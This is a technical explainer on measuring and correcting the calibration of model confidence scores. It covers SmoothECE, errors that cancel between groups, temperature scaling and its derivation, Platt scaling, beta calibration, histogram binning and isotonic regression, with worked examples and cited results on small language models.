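*SmoothECE* measures calibration error without bins. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), it takes the difference between outcome and confidence for each answer and averages these differences over nearby confidences, giving closer ones more weight. The result doesn't jump when an answer crosses a bin boundary, but it depends on the width of the smoothing window much as binned results depend on bin width. A perfectly calibrated model still scores above zero, so SmoothECE also needs a simulated noise floor.

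### Errors that cancel between groups

More data and better bins don't reveal calibration error when the errors of two groups of questions cancel. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.80 to all of its history and arithmetic answers.

| Questions | Answers | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 500 | 0.80 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 500 | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
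| Both | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The *signed gap* is average confidence minus accuracy, so a positive value indicates overconfidence. Pooled ECE is zero, and a temperature fitted to all 1,000 answers would be 1, leaving the confidences unchanged. Fitting each subject separately, with "right" and "wrong" as the two outcomes, would give temperatures of about 2.2 for history and 0.47 for arithmetic.

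The signed gap has no noise floor, because chance deviations above and below zero cancel out. It also needs fewer answers than ECE. With 500 answers in a group, its standard error is about 0.02. But it can miss errors at high confidence that cancel with errors at low confidence, so it should be reported alongside ECE, not instead of it.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found this kind of cancellation within single tasks. A language model answered 300 questions by looking up information over several steps, and after each step it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. Pooled ECE was 0.125. The signed gap rose from −0.17 at the first step to +0.32 at the sixth, so the model was underconfident early and overconfident late, when a warning would have been most useful. A correction fitted to all the steps together cut ECE to 0.028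 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

Computing ECE for each step did not reveal the pattern. The highest ECE at any step with at least 30 statements was 2.3 times the pooled value, a ratio that sampling noise alone could produce. When Lin and colleagues simulated a model that was perfectly calibrated at every step, the median ratio was 2.2, because steps with few statements have a high noise floor.

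### What a correction can and cannot improve

As the first section explained, the expected Brier score or log loss is the sum of a calibration loss and a refinement loss. Let a(p) be the long-run accuracy of answers with confidence p. For the Brier score the split, which *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) traces to a 1963 paper by Sanders, is

expected Brier score = E[(p − a(p))²] + E[a(p)(1 − a(p))]

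The first term is the calibration loss. The second is the refinement loss, the uncertainty that remains even when the user knows the accuracy at each confidence. For log loss, the two terms are

E[a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − p))] + E[−a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a)]

where a stands for a(p). In the earlier example of 100 answers, calibration loss made up about 0.078 of the raw log loss of 0.668.

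A correction map receives only the model's confidence, so it assigns the same corrected value to any two answers with the same confidence. If it maps different confidences to different values, the groups of answers and their accuracies stay the same, so the refinement loss doesn't change. If it maps two confidences to the same value, it usually combines groups with different accuracies, which raises the refinement loss. Merging the 0.95 and 0.70 groups in the example, which were 80% and 60% accurate, would raise it from 0.202 to 0.210.

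Since refinement loss cannot fall, any fall in the expected loss must come from better calibration. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, call this fall *Post-Hoc Improvement*:

Post-Hoc Improvement = average loss before correction − average loss after correction

Both losses come from the same test answers. The measure needs no bins, and it is negative if a correction increases the loss.

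Berta and colleagues point out that a useless correction can score well on ECE alone if it gives every answer the calibration set's average accuracy as its confidence. In the 100-answer example, this would reduce ECE to zero, lower than dividing the log-odds does, but it would slightly worsen the Brier score, which the division improves. In CalArena, correction maps built from bins often scored well on ECE while making the Brier score worse.

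With more than two answer options, the corrected confidence depends on more than the raw confidence, because a temperature acts on all the logits. Suppose the top option has a raw confidence of 0.50 on two questions. On the first, almost all the remaining probability is on one other option, and on the second it is spread equally over three. With T = 2, the first confidence stays near 0.50 and the second falls to 0.37. The refinement loss of the top option alone can therefore change in either direction, and so can AUROC. The argument still holds for the refinement loss computed over all the options, because a temperature never turns two different sets of option probabilities into the same set. This makes the loss over all the options the fair measure of a correction to the logits.

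Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score because log loss can be infinite. Log loss is still worth reporting, especially if the analyst fitted the temperature by minimising it.

### Why "ECE fell fourfold" misleads

Suppose two models each give 500 answers, split evenly into ten bins, with a noise floor of 0.05. Correction lowers the first model's ECE from 0.30 to 0.05 and the second's from 0.10 to 0.05. ECE falls by a factor of six for the first model and two for the second, entirely because their starting errors differ. Both corrected models are at the noise floor, so any further improvement could not be detected.

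The ratio also depends on the size of the test set. If the first correction was perfect, testing it on 5,000 answers would give a final ECE of about 0.016, and the sixfold fall would become nineteenfold. The same problem affects Guo and colleagues' result for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, where ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. With 10,000 test images and 15 bins, the noise floor is roughly 1%, so much of the final figure may be noise. The fall of about 15 points is real, but the ratio of nearly 13 is not a stable property of the network or the method.

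A large proportional drop in ECE can also bring little practical benefit. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the correction cut ECE more than fourfold, but the Brier score only fell from 0.251 to 0.229 and AUROC stayed at 0.59. A baseline that used only the step number had a Brier score of 0.228. The corrected confidences were about right on average but still did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

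### What to report

A usable report gives the following, before and after correction and on the same test answers:

- log loss or the Brier score, and the fall in it
- ECE, with the number and type of bins, and the noise floor for those bins
- the signed gap, overall and for groups chosen in advance
- AUROC or another measure of discrimination

Each estimate also needs an interval. The usual method is the *bootstrap*, which draws questions at random with replacement to make new test sets of the same size, recomputes the measure on each, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. Computing the measure before and after correction on the same draws gives an interval for the improvement. If several answers come from one document or task, whole documents or tasks should be drawn instead of single questions, because those answers are not independent.

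Bootstrapping ECE adds a second round of sampling noise and tends to push the interval upwards. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that its bootstrap intervals for SmoothECE may not contain the original estimate. The noise-floor simulation is therefore a better test of whether a model is calibrated at all. Bootstrap intervals are still useful for checking small differences. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) found an ECE of 0.097 (interval 0.075 to 0.126) for one model on 1,000 questions and 0.103 for another version of it, and could not distinguish the two statistically.

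These intervals leave out the uncertainty that comes from fitting the correction on one particular calibration set. Lin and colleagues included it by refitting the correction on every draw, which raised the upper end of the interval for the corrected ECE of 0.028 from 0.076 to 0.133.

The 100-answer example, treated as if it were a separate test set, would give this report:

| Measure | Raw | Corrected |
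|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| Log loss | 0.668 | 0.591 |
| ECE | 0.115 | 0.006 |
| Noise floor | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Signed gap | +0.095 | −0.004 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The raw ECE is more than twice its noise floor, which is good evidence of miscalibration. The corrected ECE is a tenth of its floor, lower than a perfectly calibrated model would probably get, because the counts are invented and the divisor was chosen to suit them. The Brier score improves by 0.015, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.035, and the interval for log loss also includes zero. So 100 answers are enough to show that this model is overconfident, but too few to show that the correction lowers its loss.

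## Fitting a temperature

To fit a temperature, an analyst looks for the number T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set.

1. For each calibration question, save the logit of every option and note which option is correct.
2. Divide all the logits by a trial value of T, apply the softmax, and compute the log loss over all the options.
3. Find the T with the lowest log loss.
4. Keep that T fixed and apply it in the same way to each new question. The largest probability is the corrected confidence.

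The third step is easy because there is only one number to find. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second. Trying many values and keeping the best one also works. *Lev-3B* (2026), which describes a small model for classifying computer logs, tries 121 values between 0.25 and 4. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* tries 201 values, then narrows the search around the best one. Both space the values evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each is a fixed percentage above the last.

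If the best temperature is at the edge of the search range, either the range was too narrow or no temperature works well. This is worth checking in software that stores temperatures automatically. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, studied Laya, a small model that picks from options the user supplies. In 25 of 30 retrained versions, the stored temperature for multiple-choice questions was 5, the highest value the software allowed.

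### Why there is one best temperature

The mathematics is simpler with b = 1/T, the number that multiplies the logits. Let zᵢₖ be the logit of option k on question i, let yᵢ be the correct option, and let pᵢₖ(b) be the probability of option k after multiplying the logits by b. The log loss over n questions is

L(b) = (1/n) Σᵢ [log Σₖ exp(b·zᵢₖ) − b·zᵢ,yᵢ]

and its first and second derivatives are

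L′(b) = (1/n) Σᵢ [Σₖ pᵢₖ(b)·zᵢₖ − zᵢ,yᵢ]

L″(b) = (1/n) Σᵢ Varₖ(zᵢₖ)

The last line contains the variance of the question's logits, weighted by the probabilities pᵢₖ(b). A variance can't be negative, so the loss is convex in b, and any local minimum a search finds is also the global minimum.

The sum Σₖ pᵢₖ(b)·zᵢₖ is the question's *expected logit*, the average of its logits weighted by the model's own probabilities. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where the mean logit of the correct option equals the mean expected logit. If the mean expected logit is higher, the probabilities favour the high-scoring options more than the correct answers justify, and b is too large. An analyst can find the best b by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it, checking each time which of the two means is larger.

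Mattei and Loureiro rewrite this condition in terms of *entropy*, the average log loss a model would have if its probabilities were exactly right. At the best temperature, the actual log loss on the calibration set equals the average entropy of the corrected probabilities. The model can still be miscalibrated, because questions with too much entropy can offset questions with too little.

### When the best temperature is zero or infinite

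If the model gets every calibration question right, raising its confidence always lowers the loss, and the best T is zero. Mattei and Loureiro point out that this probably happens because the calibration set is too small. A model with 95% accuracy will answer 30 questions without an error about one time in five, and the fit would then push all its confidences to 1. They suggest either slightly penalising extreme values or requiring T to be at least 1, although a minimum of 1 also prevents the fit from correcting underconfidence.

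At the opposite extreme, the best T is infinite, which gives every option the same probability. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (Ding, Han and colleagues, 2020) proves that this happens when the mean logit of the correct options is no higher than the mean logit of all the options. The slope L′(0) is then zero or positive, so any move away from b = 0 raises the loss.

With two options, the fitted T is infinite when the logit gaps on the wrong answers total at least as much as the gaps on the right ones. Suppose a model gets six questions right with a gap of 1 and four wrong with a gap of 2. The totals are 6 and 8, so the fit gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, even though 60% are right. No positive temperature can help much because the model was more confident when it was wrong. This case is an exception to Mattei and Loureiro's statement that a unique best temperature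 exists as soon as the calibration set includes one error.

### Two logit gaps and one temperature

Suppose a model answers two-option questions, and the gap between its two logits is always 3. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.95, but only 80% of its answers are right. An accuracy of 0.8 corresponds to log-odds of ln 4, so the best temperature satisfies 3/T = ln 4, which gives T = 2.16.

Both conditions from the derivation hold at this temperature. If the logits are 3 and 0, the correct option's logit averages 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and the correction lowers the expected logit from 2.86 to that average. It also lowers the log loss from 0.649 to 0.500 and raises the entropy from 0.191 to 0.500, so the two are equal.

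Checking whether one temperature is enough takes at least two different gaps, because T can be chosen to match any single accuracy above 50%. Suppose half the answers have a gap of 4 and are right 88% of the time, and the other half have a gap of 1 and are right 62% of the time. The raw confidences are 0.98 and 0.73, and dividing the gaps by 2 lowers them to 0.88 and 0.62. One temperature fits both halves because the log-odds of the accuracies, 1.99 and 0.49, are in almost the same 4 to 1 ratio as the gaps.

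If instead 73% of the small-gap answers are correct, those answers are already calibrated at T = 1, while the large-gap answers still need T = 2. No single temperature fits both groups, so the fitted temperature depends on what the analyst minimises.

### Log loss or ECE

| Choice of T | T | Confidence, gap 4 (88% right) | Confidence, gap 1 (73% right) | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
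| No correction | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.052 | 0.541 |
| Lowest log loss | 1.79 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.059 | 0.487 |
| Lowest ECE | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.051 | 0.540 |
| Average confidence equal to accuracy | 1.43 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.062 | 0.493 |

Minimising log loss is the better choice for most uses, even though it makes ECE slightly worse in this example. Perfectly calibrated confidences would have a log loss of 0.475, so a temperature of 1.79 removes about four fifths of the avoidable loss. Minimising ECE leaves the model almost unchanged, and its confidences imply an error rate of 2% on answers that are wrong 12% of the time.

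ECE is also harder to minimise. In this example it has a second minimum near T = 2, so a search could stop at either minimum. On real data, ECE jumps whenever a change in T moves an answer into another bin, and the search partly minimises sampling noise. Some studies have used it anyway, including *MOMO* (2021), which describes a system for sorting medical scans into an archive. *MOMO* picks the temperature with the lowest ECE and states that the resulting confidences are guaranteed to be meaningful probabilities, but the example above shows that no choice of T can guarantee this.

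The last row of the table uses *expectation consistency*, which sets T so that average confidence equals accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro report that it performs comparably to minimising log loss and did better on some synthetic tasks. Its signed gap on the calibration set is always zero, whereas the log-loss fit in this example leaves the model underconfident by 0.035 on average. Minimising the Brier score would give almost the same temperature, about 1.4. When one temperature fits all the answers, as in the 88% and 62% case, the criteria give the same T.

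Khan and Misri found a larger conflict in real model output when they tested Laya on 1,065 questions that another language model had written and labelled. A single temperature, fitted by log loss, lowered the log loss for "right or wrong" from 0.694 to 0.660 on held-out questions, but raised ECE from 0.073 to 0.173 and the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.219. The model was very overconfident on questions with 12 options and slightly underconfident on those with three to five. Log loss penalises confident errors heavily, so the 12-option questions probably dominated the fit. Separate temperatures for each question type and number of options brought all three measures below their original values, with an ECE of 0.039. A fall in log loss is therefore not enough evidence that a single temperature has worked.

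### What a temperature preserves

Applying a temperature never changes how the model ranks the options, so its answer, its accuracy and the share of questions with the correct option among its top two all stay the same.

It is often said that temperature scaling also preserves the order of confidence across questions, so that the answers the model is least sure of stay the same. This is true with two options but not with more. Let gⱼ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of another option j. Then

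confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ/T))

where the sum runs over all the options except the top one. With two options the sum has a single term, so the answer with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every T. With more options, the result depends on how many rivals there are and how far behind they are.

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −20, −20 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
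| 1.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

The logits (1, 0, −20, −20) have one close rival to the top option, and (1.8, 0, 0, 0) have three that are further behind. At T = 1, the first set gives its top option a higher probability than the second does. Lowering the temperature shrinks the probabilities of distant rivals faster than those of close ones, so this order reverses once T falls below about 0.73.

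Temperature scaling can change the order of confidences across questions because it acts on all the logits. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general derivation. Khan and Misri write that temperature scaling "cannot reorder anything", but their plot shows a cloud of points, whereas a fixed order would produce a rising curve. On the 12-option questions, the median raw confidence was 0.999, and the middle 80% of corrected confidences ranged from 0.41 to 0.93. *Lev-3B* correctly limits the claim to two-option tasks.

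Applying a temperature to multiple-choice logits can raise or lower AUROC, and may change which answers are sent for review. Dividing the log-odds of the top confidence by a temperature, as in the first section's example, keeps the answers in the same order of confidence but cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it.

### Other properties

Mattei and Loureiro prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature makes the probabilities on any single question more even by almost any reasonable measure. Entropy rises, and the combined probability of the top one, two or three options cannot increase.

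Temperature scaling can move the average probability over many questions further from even, even when each individual probability moves closer to it. Suppose a model gives diagnosis A a probability of 0.99 for one patient and 0.20 for another, so the average is 0.595. With T = 2, the probabilities become 0.91 and 0.33, and the average rises to 0.62. Anyone who adds up probabilities to estimate how common a diagnosis is should therefore check the total again after scaling.

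A second result is that, of all the probability distributions with a given entropy (level of uncertainty), temperature scaling produces the one closest to the original. Closeness here is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The proof assumes that there is a single most probable option and that no option has zero probability. But the same T applies to every question, and the result does not guarantee that it gives each one the right entropy.

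They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the model's answer. A general linear correction multiplies the list of logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each result. If it keeps the same top option for every possible list of logits, it must give the same probabilities as temperature scaling at some temperature. A more flexible correction therefore has to be nonlinear or risk changing some answers.

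For text longer than one token, the effect of the temperature depends on where it is applied. Dividing the summed score of a whole label by T is ordinary temperature scaling, with all the properties above, but applying T separately at each token and then multiplying the probabilities is a different operation. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token example in which raising the per-token temperature over part of its range lowers the entropy of the whole text.

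### Fitting from saved probabilities

An analyst who has saved the option probabilities but not the logits can still fit a temperature, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

pₖ(T) = pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The logarithm of an option's probability equals its logit minus a constant shared by all the question's options, and the rescaling removes that constant. The first section's four options had probabilities of 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. Their square roots, rescaled to sum to 1, are 0.55, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.12, the same values as dividing the logits by 2 gave. When there are more than two options, the method needs all their probabilities, not only the top confidence.

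If the software has already applied a temperature, the total temperature is that value multiplied by the fitted one. Laya's software divided the logits for 12-option questions by 0.5, and Khan and Misri fitted a further temperature of 4.20 to the resulting probabilities, giving a total of 2.10.

Rounding the saved probabilities can seriously distort the fit. At T = 4, an option with an original probability of 0.000001 has about 3% of the weight of a top option whose probability is near 1. If the file keeps only four decimals, the smaller probability rounds to zero and stays zero at every temperature. If that option was the correct one, the log loss is infinite whatever the value of T. The analyst then has to replace the zeros with some small number, and the fitted temperature depends on the number chosen.

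In Khan and Misri's data, 99% of the 12-option questions had at least one probability rounded to zero. These are the temperatures they fitted using each of three values in place of zero.

| Replacement for zero | Fitted T |
|---|---|
| 0.000000001 | 4.20 |
| 0.000001 | 2.84 |
| 0.00005 | 2.25 |

Suppose the top option has a probability of almost 1 and the other eleven are recorded as zero. At T = 4, replacing the zeros with the smallest value gives a confidence of 0.94, while the largest gives 0.52. A smaller replacement value therefore needs a higher temperature to reach the same confidence. The three replacement values worked almost equally well, with a calibration error averaged over question types of 0.076 to 0.078. The correction therefore still worked despite the rounding, as long as the analyst used the same replacement value for fitting and for new questions, but the fitted temperature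 means little. The same problem can arise if a provider returns only the most probable tokens and one of the option letters isn't among them, which is another reason to save logits or unrounded log-probabilities.

### Fitting without seeing any probabilities

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows how to fit a temperature when the provider hides all probabilities. The method works for true-or-false questions and uses *logit bias*, a setting in some APIs that adds a chosen amount to a token's logit.

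Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the model gives "True" a probability of at least 0.9. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.20, so the analyst subtracts 2.20 from the logit of "True" and asks the question with random sampling turned off. The model answers "True" only if its original probability was 0.9 or higher. Each call therefore shows only whether the hidden probability is above or below the threshold. Repeated calls could narrow down the probability, but Plaud and colleagues use only one call per question, with a threshold drawn at random.

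They then estimate the log loss from these single bits. Let t be the threshold, let B be 1 if the hidden probability is at least t and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if "True" is correct and 0 otherwise. The estimate for one question is

log 2 + b · (σ(b · log(t/(1 − t))) − y) · (B − 1[t ≤ 0.5]) / (g(t) · t · (1 − t))

where σ converts log-odds to a probability, 1[t ≤ 0.5] is 1 when the threshold is at most 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and g(t) is the density from which the analyst draws thresholds. Averaged over random thresholds, this equals the ordinary log loss at every b. The analyst can compute it for any temperature without asking the model again.

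The factor B − 1[t ≤ 0.5] is zero unless the threshold lies between 0.5 and the hidden probability, so many questions add only the constant log 2 and do not affect the fitted temperature. The constant is needed because, as T grows, the loss should approach that of a model that always gives a probability of 0.5, which is log 2. A simpler version of the estimate falls to zero instead, and minimising it can produce a temperature that is far too high.

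Enough thresholds also need to fall near 0 and 1, where confident errors have the most effect on log loss. In simulations with 2,048 calibration examples, evenly spread thresholds worked well for mildly overconfident models but became unreliable for extremely overconfident ones. Plaud and colleagues recommend a distribution of thresholds that places more of them near 0 and 1.

The tests used four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The questions came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam converted into true-or-false statements. Each fit used 1,024 of the original questions and was repeated on 100 random splits. On held-out questions, the method achieved on average over 98% of the improvement from ordinary temperature scaling, with one call per example. Recovering the hidden probabilities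 through repeated calls took about five or six calls per example to do as well.

Plaud and colleagues simulated most of these calls to save computing time, using saved probabilities to compute the bits. They first checked 4,000 real calls, and every one matched. The result is good evidence that single bits carry enough information to fit one number, at least with about a thousand questions. They have not proved that the fitted temperature approaches the best one as the calibration set grows, and the method does not extend directly to questions with more than two options.

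The correction is less convenient to apply to new questions. Plaud and colleagues suggest setting the interface's sampling temperature to the fitted T, so that the model answers "True" with the corrected probability. But each call still returns only "True" or "False", so getting a confidence for one question takes many samples or several more threshold calls.

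## Platt scaling, isotonic regression and other correction maps

When a model's confidence is a single probability that its answer is right, such as a percentage it states, temperature scaling cannot move that probability from one side of 0.5 to the other. It therefore cannot correct some models well.

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 30% of them right, so its ECE is 0.60. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 0.75, a temperature of 10 lowers it to 0.55, and a temperature of 100 lowers it to 0.505, which still leaves an ECE of 0.205. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves the general limit. If every raw confidence is above 1/2 and accuracy is below 1/2, no temperature can bring ECE down to 1/2 minus accuracy:

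1. A confidence above 1/2 has positive log-odds. Dividing by a positive T keeps them positive, so every corrected confidence is above 1/2, and so is their average.
2. ECE adds up the absolute gaps in the bins. A sum of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the sum, so ECE is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy.
3. Average confidence is above 1/2 and accuracy is below it, so that difference is more than 1/2 minus accuracy.

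The argument works for any choice of bins, but it applies only to a binary, right-or-wrong confidence. A temperature applied to the logits of K options can lower the top probability towards 1/K, so the same steps give a limit of 1/K minus accuracy. With four options, this limit is above zero only for a model that does worse than guessing.

### Platt scaling

*Platt scaling* adds an offset. It turns a raw confidence p into

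q = σ(a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

where σ converts log-odds to a probability, a is the slope and b is the offset. With b = 0 this is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. In the example above, a = 1 and b = −3.04 move the log-odds from 2.20 to −0.85, which is a confidence of 0.30, and ECE falls to zero.

The analyst fits the map by moving any confidence of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inward, converting each calibration answer's confidence to log-odds, and running an ordinary logistic regression of correctness on those log-odds. The regression finds the slope a and intercept b that minimize log loss. The derivative of the average loss with respect to b is the average corrected confidence q minus the share of correct answers. This derivative is zero at the minimum, so the average corrected confidence equals accuracy on the calibration set. Fitting a temperature by log loss does not guarantee this equality.

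Platt scaling can also fit the example from the previous section that a single temperature could not, in which answers with a logit gap of 4 were right 88% of the time and answers with a gap of 1 were right 73% of the time. A slope of 0.33 and an offset of 0.66 match both groups exactly. On real data, Khan and Misri fitted a slope of 0.25 and an offset of −0.45 to Laya's questions with the most options. That map turns a confidence of 0.999 into 0.78 and 0.9 into 0.52. Their code also pulls the slope towards 1 and the offset towards 0, so the map changes confidences little when there are few labels.

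Some software applies the curve to the raw probability instead, as q = σ(a · p + b). Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, point out that no choice of a and b leaves every confidence unchanged, so this version will spoil a model that is already calibrated. With a = 4 and b = −2, the curve follows the diagonal closely around 0.5 but turns 0.99 into 0.88. They also show that the S-shape arises when the scores of right answers and of wrong answers both follow normal distributions with the same variance, because the log-odds of being right are then a linear function of the score. A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, which is plausible for log-odds but not for a probability between 0 and 1.

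When the map includes an offset, a small or unrepresentative calibration set can produce a negative slope, which reverses the order of the confidences. The map also corrects only the confidence in the chosen answer and leaves the other options' probabilities unchanged. On a yes-or-no question, a corrected confidence of 0.3 implies that the opposite answer is right 70% of the time, and the analyst has to decide whether to believe that.

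Platt scaling, with only two parameters, can also leave much of the calibration error. When Hao and colleagues applied it to an average of token logits, the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU fell by only about half, from 0.183 to 0.090.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, tested 14 models on repairing bugs, fixing security flaws and revising code to address reviewers' comments. They preferred Platt scaling to temperature scaling because Platt scaling includes an offset. They left out histogram binning and isotonic regression because both easily overfit on benchmarks of the size typical in software engineering. They compared fitting one Platt curve to a whole task with fitting separate curves to groups of similar code samples. Separate curves can remove errors that cancel out between groups,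 and they helped most on the task of addressing reviewers' comments.

### Beta calibration

*Beta calibration* allows different corrections at the two ends of the scale:

q = σ(a · log p − b · log(1 − p) + c)

Setting a = b in the beta map gives Platt scaling on the log-odds, and a = b = 1 with c = 0 leaves every confidence unchanged. Near p = 1, log p is almost zero, so b affects the result much more than a does, while near p = 0 a has the larger effect. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a confidence of 0.99 falls to 0.91, while 0.01 stays at 0.01. Platt scaling with a slope of 0.75 and an offset of −1.15 would match both values, but it would turn 0.5 into 0.24, whereas the beta map turns it into 0.41.

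The analyst can fit beta calibration with a logistic regression that has two inputs, log p and −log(1 − p). Their coefficients, a and b, should not be negative, because the calibrated probability may then fall as the raw confidence rises. If one is negative, Kull and colleagues suggest fixing it at zero and refitting. On 41 data sets, beta calibration had significantly lower log loss and Brier score than the S-curve on raw probabilities for two older types of classifier that push their probabilities towards 0 and 1.

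Beta calibration's extra parameter is most useful for a score that covers the whole range from 0 to 1, as P(True) can. If all the confidences are above 0.5, log p only varies between −0.69 and 0, so a is hard to estimate from the data, and beta calibration is unlikely to improve much on Platt scaling.

### Histogram binning

*Histogram binning* replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on the calibration set:

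q = (number of correct calibration answers in the bin) / (number of calibration answers in the bin)

For the 100 answers in the first section, it turns 0.95 into 0.80, 0.70 into 0.60 and 0.45 into 0.50. It assumes nothing about the shape of the error, so it can follow a real dip in accuracy at high confidence, which Platt scaling with a positive slope cannot. It also works on stated confidences of exactly 100%, because it never computes log-odds.

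Histogram binning loses detail because it gives every answer in a bin the same corrected confidence. Two answers just either side of a bin boundary can also get very different ones. Each bin's value is unreliable if the bin holds few answers. With 20 answers in a bin and an accuracy of 0.7, the standard error is 0.10, so the map can add more error than it removes. In Guo and colleagues' tests, histogram binning raised the ECE of the old five-layer image network from 4.9% to 6.5%, whereas temperature scaling lowered it. Khan and Misri's code requires at least ten answers per bin to guard against small samples. A bin with no calibration answers needs a default value, and one common choice is the overall accuracy.

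### Isotonic regression

*Isotonic regression* lets the data choose the bins. Among all the maps that never fall as raw confidence rises, it finds the one with the lowest Brier score on the calibration set. The method is called *pooling adjacent violators*:

1. Sort the calibration answers by confidence, and give each a value of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. Go through them from lowest to highest. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, pool the two and give both their average.
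3. If the pooled value is now lower than the block before it, pool again, and continue until nothing is out of order.

The table shows the procedure on six answers.

| Raw confidence | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) or wrong (0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pool 0.70 with 0.81 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Pool 0.62 with that block | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
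| Pool 0.90 with that block | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The fitted map has three levels. Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, but the example shows its two weaknesses. Four answers that the model ranked differently now have the same confidence, and the end values of 0 and 1 are each based on one answer. If a new answer's confidence is raised from 0.97 to 1 and the answer turns out wrong, the log loss is infinite unless the software caps it.

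In 832 experiments with two-class tabular data, Berta and colleagues found that isotonic regression improved the Brier score by 0.002 on average but raised log loss by 0.16, with an interval that just includes zero. A variant called *centred isotonic regression* removes most of the ties. It maps each block's average confidence to the block's accuracy and connects these points with straight lines. In the example, 0.70 would become 0.36 and 0.90 would become 0.84. The variant had the same problem with log loss, because the ends of the map can remain at 0 and 1.

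### Eleven small models

Shen's study compares three of these maps on stated confidence. It covers eleven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which tests grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The prompt asked for an answer letter and a whole-number confidence. For each dataset, Shen fitted the maps on 200 questions and tested them on the rest, 1,271 for ARC-Challenge and 617 for TruthfulQA.

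Before running the models, Shen noticed that the correct option came first in all 817 TruthfulQA questions, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. After shuffling, always choosing A scored 24.8%.

The table gives ECE for eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set. The limit is 1/2 minus accuracy.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Limit | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
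|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.245 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.276 | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 42.9% | 0.071 | 0.412 | 0.101 | 0.116 | 0.071 |
| Llama3.1-8B, ARC | 75.8% | none | 0.164 | 0.114 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Llama3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | none | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ARC | 75.0% | none | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
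| Gemma3-12B, TruthfulQA | 67.1% | none | 0.262 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | none | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |

In eight of the 22 combinations, the fitted temperature reached 100, the maximum Shen allowed, and the model stayed badly overconfident. Shen reports that ECE in all eight ended within one percentage point of its proven lower bound. In the published figures, five are that close and the other three are 1.5 to 3.0 points above the bound. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that ECE cannot fall below the bound.

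In Shen's results, Platt scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in 15 of 22 combinations, often by a wide margin. Temperature scaling had the lower ECE in six, by 0.001 to 0.019, and the two tied in one. Shen's statement that Platt scaling and isotonic regression beat temperature scaling throughout is therefore too strong. All three maps made ECE worse for Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, which was already nearly calibrated. Shen chose temperatures by minimising ECE. Minimising log loss, as is standard, might have given somewhat different figures.

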